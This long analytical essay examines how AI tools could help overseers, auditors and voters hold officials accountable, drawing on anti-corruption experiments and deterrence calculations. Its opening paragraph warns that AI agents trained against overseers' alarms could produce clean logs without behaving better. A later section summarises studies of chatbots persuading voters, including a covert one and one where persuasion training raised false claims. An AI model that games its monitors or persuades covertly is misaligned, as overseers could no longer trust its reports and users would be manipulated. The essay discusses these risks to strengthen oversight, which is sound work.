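The lesson applies most directly to AI agents that work for a government. If a ministry or its supplier trained its agents to set off fewer of the overseers' alarms, the agents' logs could become cleaner without the agents behaving any better. Overseers should insist that nobody uses their alarms to train the agents. They should also compare what the agents wrote with what they did, such as which payments they stopped.

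### Discrediting the checkers

If the auditor finds the list anyway, the minister can try to discredit her. Forethought expects that powerful actors could use AI to write convincing attacks on the people, institutions and tools that help others understand events, or could sabotage the tools directly. They could also obscure important facts with technicalities and publish many readable reports and news stories on other subjects. The tobacco and sugar industries did similar things with human labour.

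These campaigns can work without making anyone believe something false. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argues that they make people realise how hard it is to tell what is true, and people then fall back on loyalty to their own side. The minister could publish ten technical critiques of the auditor's method, and most readers would conclude that experts disagree.

In the past, government campaigns to distort the truth tended to limit themselves, because they needed willing helpers and greater distortion provoked more opposition, which left fewer people willing to help. Forethought points out that automated labour weakens this limit. In its pessimistic scenario, companies and countries with a lot of computing power easily distract the public. They may also mislead themselves, because their own AI systems learn from the same distorted information, or they may keep good information for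 themselves. Forethought isn't sure which is more likely.

An auditor can publish her method and error rate before she investigates anyone, so that a minister can't say she designed the method to catch him. Provenance tracing should also help, because Forethought thinks provenance is hard to fake. But politicians would probably respond to such tools by using subtler language.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

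Checking whether a plan has some property is often easier than inventing a plan that has it. Clever lawyers might need months to draft an emergency law that looks harmless but lets a president postpone elections indefinitely. A model can check in minutes whether a given law would allow this, and can run the same check on every bill. If most of what a government does is visible, this could make up for overseers having much less computing power.

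A checker has to know what to look for. A president could use a pensions bill to lower the retirement age for judges, then appoint replacements who will later let him postpone the election. A model that searched the bill for changes to election law would find nothing. The overseer has to think of every method the president might use, because any one she misses could be enough for him to succeed.

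She can narrow his options by asking about effects instead of methods. For each bill, she could ask who will be able to remove the president once it passes, and who appoints those people. That question would catch the retirement age trick and many others, but answering it would take much more judgement, so it would produce more false alarms.

Overseers also learn about a trick later than the people who use it. Once somebody exposes it, every overseer can start checking for it, which is a serious problem for a mayor who rigs contracts every year. But those checks come too late to stop a president who needs to succeed only once.

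### Ten traces

The minister's scheme leaves traces, such as the request for photos, the spreadsheet and the complaints from claimants. Suppose there are ten, and the overseers have a 90% chance of missing each one. If these chances are independent, they miss all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. They would therefore catch him about two times in three, even though they miss nine-tenths of the evidence on average. They can't detect an act that leaves no trace, however good their tools are.

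| Traces left | Chance that all escape if each escapes 90% of the time | Chance if each escapes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 11% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% |
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If the overseers double their chance of noticing each trace, the minister can roughly cancel the improvement by leaving half as many. But hiding a trace can create new ones. If he has a technician delete six files, he may leave a record of the deletion and a technician who knows about it. He then leaves six traces instead of four, which lowers his chance of escaping notice from 66% to 53%.

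The assumption of independence matters a lot. If all ten traces are in a system that the minister controls, he may be able to remove them together. A 30% chance that he can do this raises his overall chance of escaping from 35% to about 54%. Keeping copies of the records in different institutions would help, even if nobody got better at reading them.

Repetition helps the overseers even more. If he drew up five such lists, each with a 35% chance of escaping detection, he would get away with all five only about 0.5% of the time.

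Overseers have the advantage when a principal has to repeat an act that passes through systems other people run and hurts many people who can complain. Most abuses involving benefits and contracts are like this. The principal has the advantage when he needs to succeed only once, every person and system carrying out the order answers to him, and he can test his plan against the overseers' tools beforehand. A secret military operation can meet all of these conditions. Obedient AI makes more acts resemble a secret operation because fewer outsiders handle the work.

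Decisions to do nothing are especially hard to detect. If a minister tells his fraud unit to leave a donor's company alone, no payment stops and nobody has a reason to complain. An auditor could still apply the unit's selection rules to every company and ask why the unit never investigated this one.

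## Putting findings before voters

Federal auditors found that São Francisco do Conde, a municipality in north-eastern Brazil, had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The company it hired had no construction experience and gave the mayor's family an apartment, according to Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*. Voters can remove a mayor at the next election without waiting for a prosecution, which can take years.

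A finding like this will change a voter's choice only if she sees it, didn't already know it and believes it. She also has to care about it more than about whatever she likes in the mayor, and have another candidate she is willing to vote for. Suppose an anti-corruption group sends a leaflet to 1,000 of the mayor's supporters. If 60% read it, half of those didn't already know, 60% of those believe it, 30% of those care enough and 30% of those can accept another candidate, about 16 people switch. If all 1,000 read it and the other percentages stayed the same, only 27 would switch.

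### Brazil's 2004 elections

Ferraz and Finan used Brazil's audit lottery to test whether published findings made mayors less likely to be re-elected. They compared 205 municipalities whose audit reports came out before the October 2004 elections with 168 whose reports came out afterwards. All had first-term mayors who could stand again. Because a lottery decided the order, the two groups should have been similar, except that voters in the second group voted without seeing the report.

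On average, early publication lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An average near zero isn't surprising, because some voters learned that their mayor was worse than they thought and others that he was better. Ferraz and Finan therefore counted the violations in each report (rigged purchasing, diverted money or inflated prices). When the report came out before the vote, about 53% of mayors with no violations were re-elected, compared with about 20% of those with three. When it came out afterwards, about 40% were re-elected, almost regardless of what the auditors later found.

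In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, publishing a report with two violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points, and publishing a report with three cut it by almost fourteen. This estimate leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. When those municipalities are included, the estimated effect of each extra violation is about half as large and could be due to chance.

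The reports mattered much more where a local AM radio station could broadcast them. These are the estimated effects of early publication on a mayor's chance of re-election, using all 373 municipalities:

| Violations in the report | No local station | One local station |
|---|---|---|
| None | –6 points | +17 points |
| Three | –4 points | –16 points |

Municipalities with a radio station may differ from those without one in other ways, because stations weren't placed at random. Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in education, income, population density and political competition, and the result held. But only about a quarter of the municipalities had a station, so the exact figures are uncertain.

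Rival politicians also spread the findings. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger handed out pamphlets about the audit and showed it on a large screen downtown. He won by 200 votes, and the mayor blamed the auditors for the loss.

### Six trials with almost no effect

Later trials were much less encouraging. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of Metaketa I, a set of trials that separate research teams had designed together. Each team gave randomly chosen voters a leaflet, text message or video about their politicians in the two months before an election, then asked them how they had voted.

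| Trial | What voters learned about |
|---|---|
| Benin | Their legislator's work in parliament |
| Brazil | Irregularities in municipal spending |
| Burkina Faso | The quality of public services |
| Mexico | Misconduct by the municipal government |
| Uganda 1 | Candidates' policies and experience |
| Uganda 2 | Irregularities in local budgets |

A seventh trial, about politicians' criminal records in India, never took place because of practical problems.

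Most teams first asked voters what they believed about the politician, which let them separate people for whom the information was good news from those for whom it was bad. Across 24,007 voters, good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points, and bad news raised it by 0.4 points. Neither result is distinguishable from zero, and no single trial found a clear effect on vote choice.

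This was a fairly demanding test. The combined trials had an 80% chance of detecting a change in about five votes out of 100. The information was also new to many voters, since their earlier beliefs about their politicians were almost unrelated to the facts. Dunning and colleagues repeated the analysis in 18,886 ways to check that their choices of method hadn't hidden an effect. Bad news had a statistically significant effect on vote choice in only 0.6% of those analyses.

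Metaketa I could still have missed effects that matter in a close election. The leaflet in the example above changes fewer than two votes in 100. The trials' margin of error for bad news allows for a loss of up to 2.8 points, and if all those votes went to the main challenger, the mayor's lead would shrink by 5.6 points. Part of the contrast with Ferraz and Finan arises because they measured how often mayors won, and a small loss of votes can unseat many mayors if their races are close.

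Dunning and colleagues think the campaigns failed mainly because they didn't change what voters thought of their politicians' honesty and effort. In some trials, many people hadn't understood the information. The evidence for other explanations was weaker. The effect was no stronger among voters who found the source credible or in places with more competitive elections, and it didn't depend on whether voters shared the politician's party or ethnic group. Some politicians seem to have tried to undermine bad news about themselves, but the trials where none did so also found no effect.

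### Disapproval without punishment

Voters may also believe a finding, disapprove, and vote for the politician anyway. For *Norms versus Action*, Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019) worked with the accounts court of the Brazilian state of Pernambuco during the 2016 municipal elections. Telling some voters about official wrongdoing by their own mayor had no effect on how they said they had voted, even though voters strongly rejected a hypothetical mayor who had done the same kind of thing.

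Boas and colleagues think that the hypothetical answers reflect a real norm against corruption, but that jobs, health services and attitudes to local political families matter more on election day. Their result is a good reason to distrust polls that ask people whether they would vote for a corrupt politician.

News of corruption can also discourage people from voting. Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015), in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, studied Mexico's 2009 municipal elections. Their trial covered 2,360 voting precincts in three states (J-PAL, *Information Dissemination Campaign and Voters' Behavior in the 2009 Municipal Elections*) and used information from federal audits of a fund for local infrastructure (Sacramone-Lutz, *Brief 17*). They found that learning about corruption reduced support for the incumbent's party, but also reduced turnout and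 support for the challenger, and weakened people's attachment to parties. Telling voters how much the municipality had spent overall had no significant effect on the incumbent's share of the vote, J-PAL reports.

If both sides lose supporters, the corrupt mayor may stay in office. Suppose he leads by 520 votes to 480, and 5% of each side stay at home after reading a leaflet about the finding. He loses 26 votes but still wins by 494 to 456, and his lead falls only from 40 votes to 38.

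### Good news and wide reach

Some campaigns did change votes, often by helping politicians with better records than voters expected. In Metaketa I's Mexican trial, official results showed that information about misconduct increased the incumbent party's vote share, though less where the misconduct was worse. Voters may have expected even more corruption than the auditors found. This result conflicts with the trial's survey of voters, but the team trusted the official results more because the survey's secret-ballot method had confused many people.

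*Mass Political Information on Social Media* (Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) tested Facebook advertisements about irregularities in municipal spending before Mexico's 2018 elections. Where auditors had found little or nothing wrong, the incumbent party gained six to seven percentage points in targeted precincts. The effect was larger where the campaign targeted 80% of a municipality's electorate than where it targeted 20%, and it spread to untargeted precincts. It was also stronger in places with closer social ties, which suggests that people discussed what they had seen.

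Wide reach could explain much of the difference between Brazil in 2004 and Metaketa I. When a radio station reports on the road, people across the town know that everyone else has heard about it too, while a leaflet reaches one person at home. Three Metaketa teams also gave voters information in public. In those trials, good news had a large effect, although most of it came from one trial, and bad news still had none.

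Information can also improve politicians' behaviour before anyone votes. *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2018) describes a trial with a Ugandan organisation that scored local politicians every year between the 2011 and 2016 elections. The organisation gave the scorecards to the constituents of randomly chosen politicians. Those politicians did their jobs better afterwards, but only in competitive seats. A politician in a safe seat has little reason to worry about a bad score. Public services didn't improve. Trials that measure only how people voted would miss the improvement in politicians' performance.

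### Loyalty to one's own side

Most voters dislike corruption, but an attack on the courts or the press may look justified to people who support the politician behind it. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party. Candidates with such a position lost about 11.7% of their votes on average, but only about 3.5% when the candidates' parties and policies resembled those in real elections.

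A candidate with 51% of the vote who lost 3.5% of their votes would fall to about 49%, so exposing an undemocratic plan could decide a close election. But a president with 60% would still have about 58%. The true loss may be smaller, since the Brazilian voters in Boas and colleagues' study were much tougher on hypothetical politicians than on their own.

### Chatbots that inform

A chatbot can explain an audit to a sceptical voter, show where the figures come from and, unlike a leaflet, answer questions. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found in a survey after Britain's July 2024 election that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their choice (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

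The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, then ran a trial with 1,147 people. Each person researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, they rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four. Research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and the two groups improved by almost the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search engine users took 20. In a further trial with 1,711 people, telling the chatbot to persuade or flatter its users made no difference to these results.

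Luettgau and colleagues didn't test whether anyone voted differently, or whether a chatbot could help people judge a particular politician. They also told participants what to research. National issues get plenty of coverage, but the only source on a small town's road contract may be one audit report. Newer chatbots can search for that report, but most of the chatbots in the trial couldn't have.

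Other evidence that chatbots inform voters is weaker. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot for comparing political parties mostly agreed that they understood politics better afterwards. But they were rating their own knowledge, and people who already liked AI reported the largest gains.

### Chatbots that persuade

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The conversations moved support for the candidates by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect outside an experiment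 is unclear.

Making a chatbot more persuasive can make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Special training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, but where these methods worked, the models also made more false claims. An anti-corruption group should not sacrifice accuracy for persuasiveness, because one false claim about the road gives the mayor an excuse to dismiss the whole audit.

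Changing someone's opinion also differs from getting her to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation increased signing by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Helping them plan how to act got more people to sign. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. But signing takes only a minute, and these experiments don't show that a chatbot can get someone to vote.

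These studies paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for whatever they like. The researchers gave some of 3,160 registered voters a chatbot that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation about the policy. If the policy had been on a ballot, those effects would be changes of about one percentage point for the stealth chatbot and 21 for the open conversation.

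The comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. But the hidden campaign also failed to reach four in ten participants, who never saw the chatbot mention basic income even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Participants found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This is reassuring for anyone worried about a company secretly steering an election by changing a chatbot's instructions, but the study didn't test special training or a biased choice of sources.

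A group that hopes chatbots will tell voters about an audit may reach few people this way. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. This fits the British survey, because a person who asks one election question in 200 conversations still counts as a user. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that even in political conversations, 89.5% of requests are practical ones for information, writing or document processing. Voters will probably need to hear about the road elsewhere before they think of asking a chatbot about it.

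### Planning a release

Suppose the anti-corruption group has audit reports on 40 towns and enough money to reach about 100,000 voters before an election.

The group should publish its findings as soon as it has checked them. Ferraz and Finan found no sign that reports released just before the vote had a different effect from earlier ones, so there is little to gain by waiting. Early release gives the mayor time to reply, reporters time to check his answer, and parties time to choose a better candidate. The group can then repeat the findings in the last few weeks before the vote, since people forget.

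There is little evidence on which messenger works best. Source credibility made no measurable difference in Metaketa I, but messages from a court may have more force with some voters. *Corruption and the Voter's Decision* (de Figueiredo, 2025) found in an experiment in Brazil that low-income voters responded to court rulings against candidates, while higher-income voters did not. The group could quote the official auditors directly and ask local radio stations to interview them. Rival candidates will probably spread the findings too, but the group shouldn't give them the reports early, because that would give the mayor's supporters a good reason to call the audit partisan.

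Judging by the Mexican advertisements, the group will probably get more from its money by concentrating on a few towns. If each town has 12,500 voters, the same budget could reach 80% of voters in ten towns or 20% in all 40. Picking the ten towns by lottery would stop the group from favouring a party, and comparing their results with those of the other 30 would show whether the campaign worked. The group could still put every report online.

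Voters also need something to compare the mayor with. Metaketa I's messages already compared politicians with others, so a comparison won't be enough by itself, but it can show voters that not every town is corrupt. A radio announcement might run:

> Federal auditors say our town paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost R$1 million. They checked a similar road in the next town and found no overpayment. The R$4 million difference is twice what our clinic spends in a year. The mayor says the ground was hard to build on, but the auditors found no documents to support this. You can read the full report and his reply at the town library. We will also broadcast what auditors have found about the other candidates who have held office.

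If the auditors find nothing wrong in one of the ten towns, the group should announce that as widely as it would announce wrongdoing. An honest mayor may gain more votes from a clean audit than a corrupt mayor would lose from a bad one.

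## Turning findings into sanctions

Voters who hear about the R$5 million road may re-elect the mayor anyway. A court could still make him repay the money or send him to prison. AI tools should help auditors find more overpriced roads, but mayors will keep overpaying if those who get caught aren't punished.

### The deterrence calculation

An official who thinks only of his own interests will break a rule unless

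chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × penalty > gain.

Suppose an official would gain 100 from rigging a contract, and the penalty is 500. If overseers detect 20% of rigged contracts and punish him in half of those cases, his expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 500 = 50, which is less than his gain. Doubling detection to 40% raises the expected penalty to 100, which only equals the gain. If overseers punish him in 5% of the cases they detect, his expected penalty is at most 25, even if they detect every rigged contract.

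Whether information or the power to punish is scarcer depends on how much room each has to improve:

| Detected | Punished once detected | Expected penalty | With certain detection | With certain punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50 | 250 | 100 |
| 20% | 5% | 5 | 25 | 100 |

If 50% of detected offenses are punished, better detection can achieve more. If only 5% are, overseers should work on punishment first, although they would need to improve both to deter him. A heavier penalty could also help, but at 20% detection and 5% punishment it would have to exceed 10,000, and judges may hesitate to impose one that severe.

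The calculation applies better to a mayor who skims money from contracts than to a president who wants permanent power. A president who succeeds may appoint the judges who would have tried him, so he risks punishment mainly if he fails.

### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared government audits with villagers' scrutiny in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to resurface a road. He told some villages, chosen at random, that government auditors would definitely come. The others had about a 4% chance of an audit. Separately, in some villages, he had hundreds of people invited to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Some invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had really cost.

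About 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing without a guaranteed audit, compared with about 19% with one. The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms clearly reduced the total missing. Villagers who came to the meetings did reduce the theft of wages, which many of them were owed personally, but not the theft of materials, which made up two-thirds of the cost.

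Officials who knew auditors were coming still couldn't account for a fifth of the money. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were faulty procedures, such as missing receipts, which look suspicious but don't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors did read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so an official risked embarrassment and perhaps his job. Olken estimated that a guaranteed audit cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

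Some officials may also have found other ways to profit. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road if an audit was coming.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that villagers' participation did reduce missing spending, but only where no audit was guaranteed. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they expect auditors to do it.

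### What Brazilian mayors feared

Brazil's audit lottery sometimes drew the same municipality twice. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared these municipalities with others being audited for the first time. Auditors found about 8% fewer corrupt acts in the municipalities that had been audited before. Ordinary mismanagement didn't fall, so the mayors hadn't simply become better administrators.

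A past audit made a police crackdown or a corruption conviction about 20% more likely. The increase was concentrated in municipalities with a judicial district, where it was about 35%.

Avis and colleagues then built a model to estimate why corruption fell. They attributed 72% of the fall to mayors' fear of legal action and other costs outside elections, 28% to fear of losing votes, and less than 1% to voters replacing corrupt mayors with better ones. This is plausible partly because they found no clear difference between first-term mayors and second-term mayors, who can't stand again immediately. But that comparison is too imprecise to rule out a real electoral effect.

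Most corrupt mayors were unlikely to face legal action, even after an audit. In the model by Avis and colleagues, a mayor with an average amount of corruption had about a 10% chance of legal action during his term without an audit, and about 12% with one. They estimated that roughly doubling the chance of an audit would reduce corruption by 15% among first-term mayors and 9% among second-term mayors, while making legal penalties 10% heavier would reduce it by about 10% in both groups. Tougher penalties therefore look like the better investment, although the estimate for audits depends heavily on the model's assumptions about mayors' expectations.

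### Warnings in Mexico and Peru

In Querétaro, Mexico, 63% of building permit applications had at least one significant irregularity, but officials rejected only 19% of the irregular ones. *Monitoring Corruption in Mexico* (Lagunes, 2016) describes an experiment in which Lagunes told the permit office that he would review 50 new applications and secretly reviewed another 50 for comparison.

For eight weeks, officials treated the applications they knew Lagunes was watching almost the same as those in the other group. He then gave senior officials a report on the problems he had found, and staff were warned to be more careful. After that, staff spent longer on the applications they knew he was watching, found more irregularities in them and rejected more of them.

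Lagunes concludes that monitoring works only when backed by a threat of punishment. That is plausible, but he didn't randomise the warning, and the threat may not have been its only effect. Staff also learned that the outsider was reading the files and could spot their mistakes, which would have made them think they were more likely to be caught.

A threat from the boss also works only if the boss wants honest staff. A commenter on Lagunes (2015), in *Monitoring as a Democratic Imperative*, points out that a corrupt boss could use audit findings to extort money from employees who want to keep their jobs.

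*Guardians of Accountability* (Lagunes 2019) reports an experiment with 200 district governments in Peru that had received money for roads, markets and other public works. Proética, an anti-corruption group, wrote to half of them, chosen at random, to tell them it was monitoring a particular project. The national comptroller wrote to confirm that it was working with Proética. The monitored projects cost about 15% less, a saving of roughly $91,000 each, and districts finished them at about the same rate as the others. Kamur reports in *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru* that the experiment cost no more than $130,000 and appears to have saved nearly $9 million.

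The savings are surprising because Peru punishes so little corruption. Courts had followed up only a few hundred of the nearly 7,000 criminal charges the comptroller initiated. District officials may have overestimated their chance of punishment, or feared an audit and bad publicity even without a trial. If they overestimated the risk, the letters could lose their effect once officials noticed that people who ignored them went unpunished. The experiment can't show how much the comptroller's backing added, because no district heard from Proética alone.

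In *Paul Lagunes, The Eye and the Whip*, a review of the book that came out of this research, Taylor (2023) asks what happens after the investigators leave and notes that the interventions may have reduced waste rather than corruption. The book's third experiment, on property tax assessments in New York, used audits without a threat of punishment and found no effect. There may have been too little corruption left to detect after a major scandal in the city in 2002.

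### Patients without the power to punish

Patients at a Ugandan health centre can complain about an absent nurse but can't dismiss her. A trial that began in 2004 tested whether information would still help them. At 25 of 50 centres, researchers gave patients and staff a report card on the centre's performance, then helped them agree on improvements. After a year, deaths of children under five were 33% lower than at the other centres, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*. A later paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017), puts the fall at 26% and reports that most of it lasted more than four years. *Power to the people?*, by Donato and Garcia Mosqueira, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the first-year results.

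Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues also tried the same meetings without the report cards in other communities, with little effect. People without the figures mostly asked for outside money and supplies, while those who had them concentrated on problems that staff and patients could fix themselves, such as absences and waiting times. This is good evidence that even people with no formal power can get results once they have the information they lacked.

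*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a much larger trial, modelled on the first, covering 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Twenty months after the meetings, care was slightly better and patients were slightly more satisfied, but there was no measurable change in how closely citizens monitored staff, how often they used the centres or how many children died.

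Raffler and colleagues think one reason is that citizens had no realistic way to punish bad staff. Local government officials did have some power over staff, and where they came to the meetings, the improvement in treatment was nearly twice as large. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, and they may have preferred centres that were already improving.

Patients had no power to dismiss staff in the first trial either, so this can't fully explain the different results. Health in Uganda had improved a lot in the ten years between the trials, which left less room for easy gains. Child mortality did fall in the parts of the larger trial where it had been highest.

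In his 2015 review of projects like these, *Social Accountability: What Does the Evidence Really Say?*, the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguishes "tactical" projects, which give citizens information in the hope that they will act on it, from "strategic" ones, which also help citizens organise and strengthen the government's ability to respond. The strategic projects had more promising results. Lagunes's experiment in Peru used a similar combination, sometimes called a "sandwich" because officials are under pressure from citizens below and reformers in government above.

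Fox's conclusion fits Peru better than it fits the first Ugandan trial. Governments that agree to back citizens may be more honest to begin with, which would make official backing look more effective than it is.

### How information can create the power to punish

In the deterrence calculation, detection and punishment are separate, but a good finding can make punishment more likely. A prosecutor may take a case only when the evidence is strong, and a legislator may turn against a president only when she expects enough colleagues to do the same.

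Suppose an official faces a penalty of 500 if punished. An AI tool doubles the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, and the better evidence raises the chance of punishment after detection from 50% to 75%. The expected penalty triples from 50 to 150, enough to deter the official. If the chance of punishment instead starts at 5% and rises to 10%, the expected penalty quadruples, but only from 5 to 20.

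The Brazilian audits led to modestly more legal action, mainly where there was a local court to take it. In Indonesia, villages that received comment forms were more likely to take serious action at a meeting, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. Villagers were no more likely to raise corruption with the forms than with invitations alone. Olken thinks the forms showed villagers how many others agreed, which made them readier to side with whoever complained. But serious action was still rare, rising from about 2% of meetings to nearly 4%.

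Officials can also avoid information that would oblige them to act. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* (Buntaine and Daniels, 2020) describes a study of 91 villages beside a Ugandan national park, which shares its ticket revenue with them for local projects. Residents of about half the villages reported by phone whether their project was going ahead. The park's chief warden certified the results and had them delivered to the three district administrators, who could discipline the officials responsible. Projects in these villages went no better than in the others, and all three administrators said they hadn't seen the reports.

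The phone service had also told residents how much money their village was due. In three cases, residents complained in person as a group, and officials were then fired, transferred or disciplined. Three cases from interviews are weak evidence, but they suggest that a public complaint can work where a confidential report fails. An overseer with an AI analysis of a minister's contracts might therefore do better to present it at a public hearing than to email it to the minister's department.

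In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman, but they shared too little of their evidence to make the dismissal last.

### The inspectors general

Most large US agencies have an inspector general, who audits the agency and investigates misconduct in it. Inspectors general can demand records and report to Congress, but they can't prosecute anyone.

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. The press reported the dismissals within hours, and senators from both parties asked for an explanation. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the required notice and dismiss them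 again.

Better investigative tools would have changed nothing here. Everyone already knew what had happened, and a court confirmed that it was illegal, but the president faced no penalty.

The dismissals also made future wrongs harder to detect. If losing an independent inspector cuts the chance of detection in an agency from 20% to 10%, and the chance of punishment after detection stays at 50%, an official's expected penalty falls from 50 to 25. Inspectors who kept their jobs may also have become more cautious. AI tools could be very useful to inspectors general, but the president can dismiss those inspectors, so Congress should give its own audit agency the same tools and access to the same records.

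### A new majority in Congress

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. This will change the administration's chance of being punished, even if nobody discovers anything new about it.

Suppose a majority in the legislature punishes half of the wrongdoing it detects among the other party's officials, but only 5% of what it detects among its own. If 20% of wrongdoing is detected and the penalty is 500, an official who does wrong faces an expected penalty of 5 under a friendly majority and 50 under a hostile one. Replacing a friendly majority with a hostile one therefore raises the expected penalty tenfold, while detecting all wrongdoing under the same majority would raise it fivefold.

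*Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?* (Raffler 2022) reports an experiment in Uganda. Raffler worked with the government to give politicians in 260 local governments training and financial information to help them oversee officials. Services improved only where the local leadership didn't belong to the ruling party. Politicians from the ruling party seem to have feared what they might uncover.

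A new majority makes some sanctions much easier than others:

| Action | What it takes | Can Democrats do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents or testimony | A committee subpoena | Yes, but a court may have to enforce it |
| Reject a nominee | A Senate majority | Yes |
| Refuse to fund a programme | A majority in either house | Yes, but the president may refuse to sign the rest of the budget |
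| Pass a law he opposes | Two-thirds of both houses | No |
| Remove him from office | A House majority and two-thirds of the Senate | No |

Prosecution is harder still, because the Justice Department answers to the president, who can also pardon federal crimes. The Federal Trade Commission can demand a company's files, but its chair also depends on the president.

A partisan majority that investigates only its opponents may punish minor mistakes, or invent wrongs, while ignoring serious wrongdoing on its own side. Strong public evidence should help by making it harder to sustain weak accusations or dismiss strong ones.

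The prospect of a new majority also makes evidence more useful before that majority takes power. If an official thinks there is an even chance that the other party will take over while the records still exist, his expected penalty is 27.5, halfway between 5 and 50. If he can delete the records first, the expected penalty falls back towards 5.

### Finding the weakest link

Suppose a legislative auditor wants to know why a ministry keeps signing overpriced contracts. She could start by choosing contracts at random and checking them thoroughly, including the finished work, because past cases include only the overpricing that someone noticed. From this sample, she estimates that the ministry signs 100 overpriced contracts a year.

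Next she counts how many of the 100 get through each link of the accountability chain. The table shows her results and what would happen if a search tool found every overpriced contract in the records she obtains, or if prosecutors and courts imposed penalties for half of the findings they believed. She assumes that each overpriced contract brings an official $100,000 and that the penalty is $500,000.

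| | Now | Perfect search | Half of believed findings punished | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Obtained | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Found | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Believed | 24 | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| Punished | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Expected penalty | $15,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

Punishment is the weakest step, since only three of the 24 findings that are believed lead to any. But improving it alone would still leave the expected penalty below the gain. Only the two improvements together would deter an official who knew the odds.

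She must then find out why prosecutors drop the other 21 cases. If the evidence shows only missing receipts, as in Indonesia, her own staff should collect stronger proof. If prosecutors have no time, they may need more people, or AI tools that assemble a case file. If they say they never saw her findings, she can present her next findings at a public hearing. If they fear the minister, she should look for a person or body he can't dismiss, such as a state prosecutor, a court that hears claims from losing bidders, or a committee chaired by the opposition.

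She should compare how much money and time each improvement would take, because the weakest step may also be the hardest to fix. A $50,000 search tool that raises the number of punishments from three to six could be a better first step than a court reform that might take ten years. After a year or two she should check another random sample, since officials may have learned to keep worse records.

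If everyone who could punish a minister depends on him, whoever holds the evidence can still store copies with an institution the minister doesn't control. The next government may be willing to use them.
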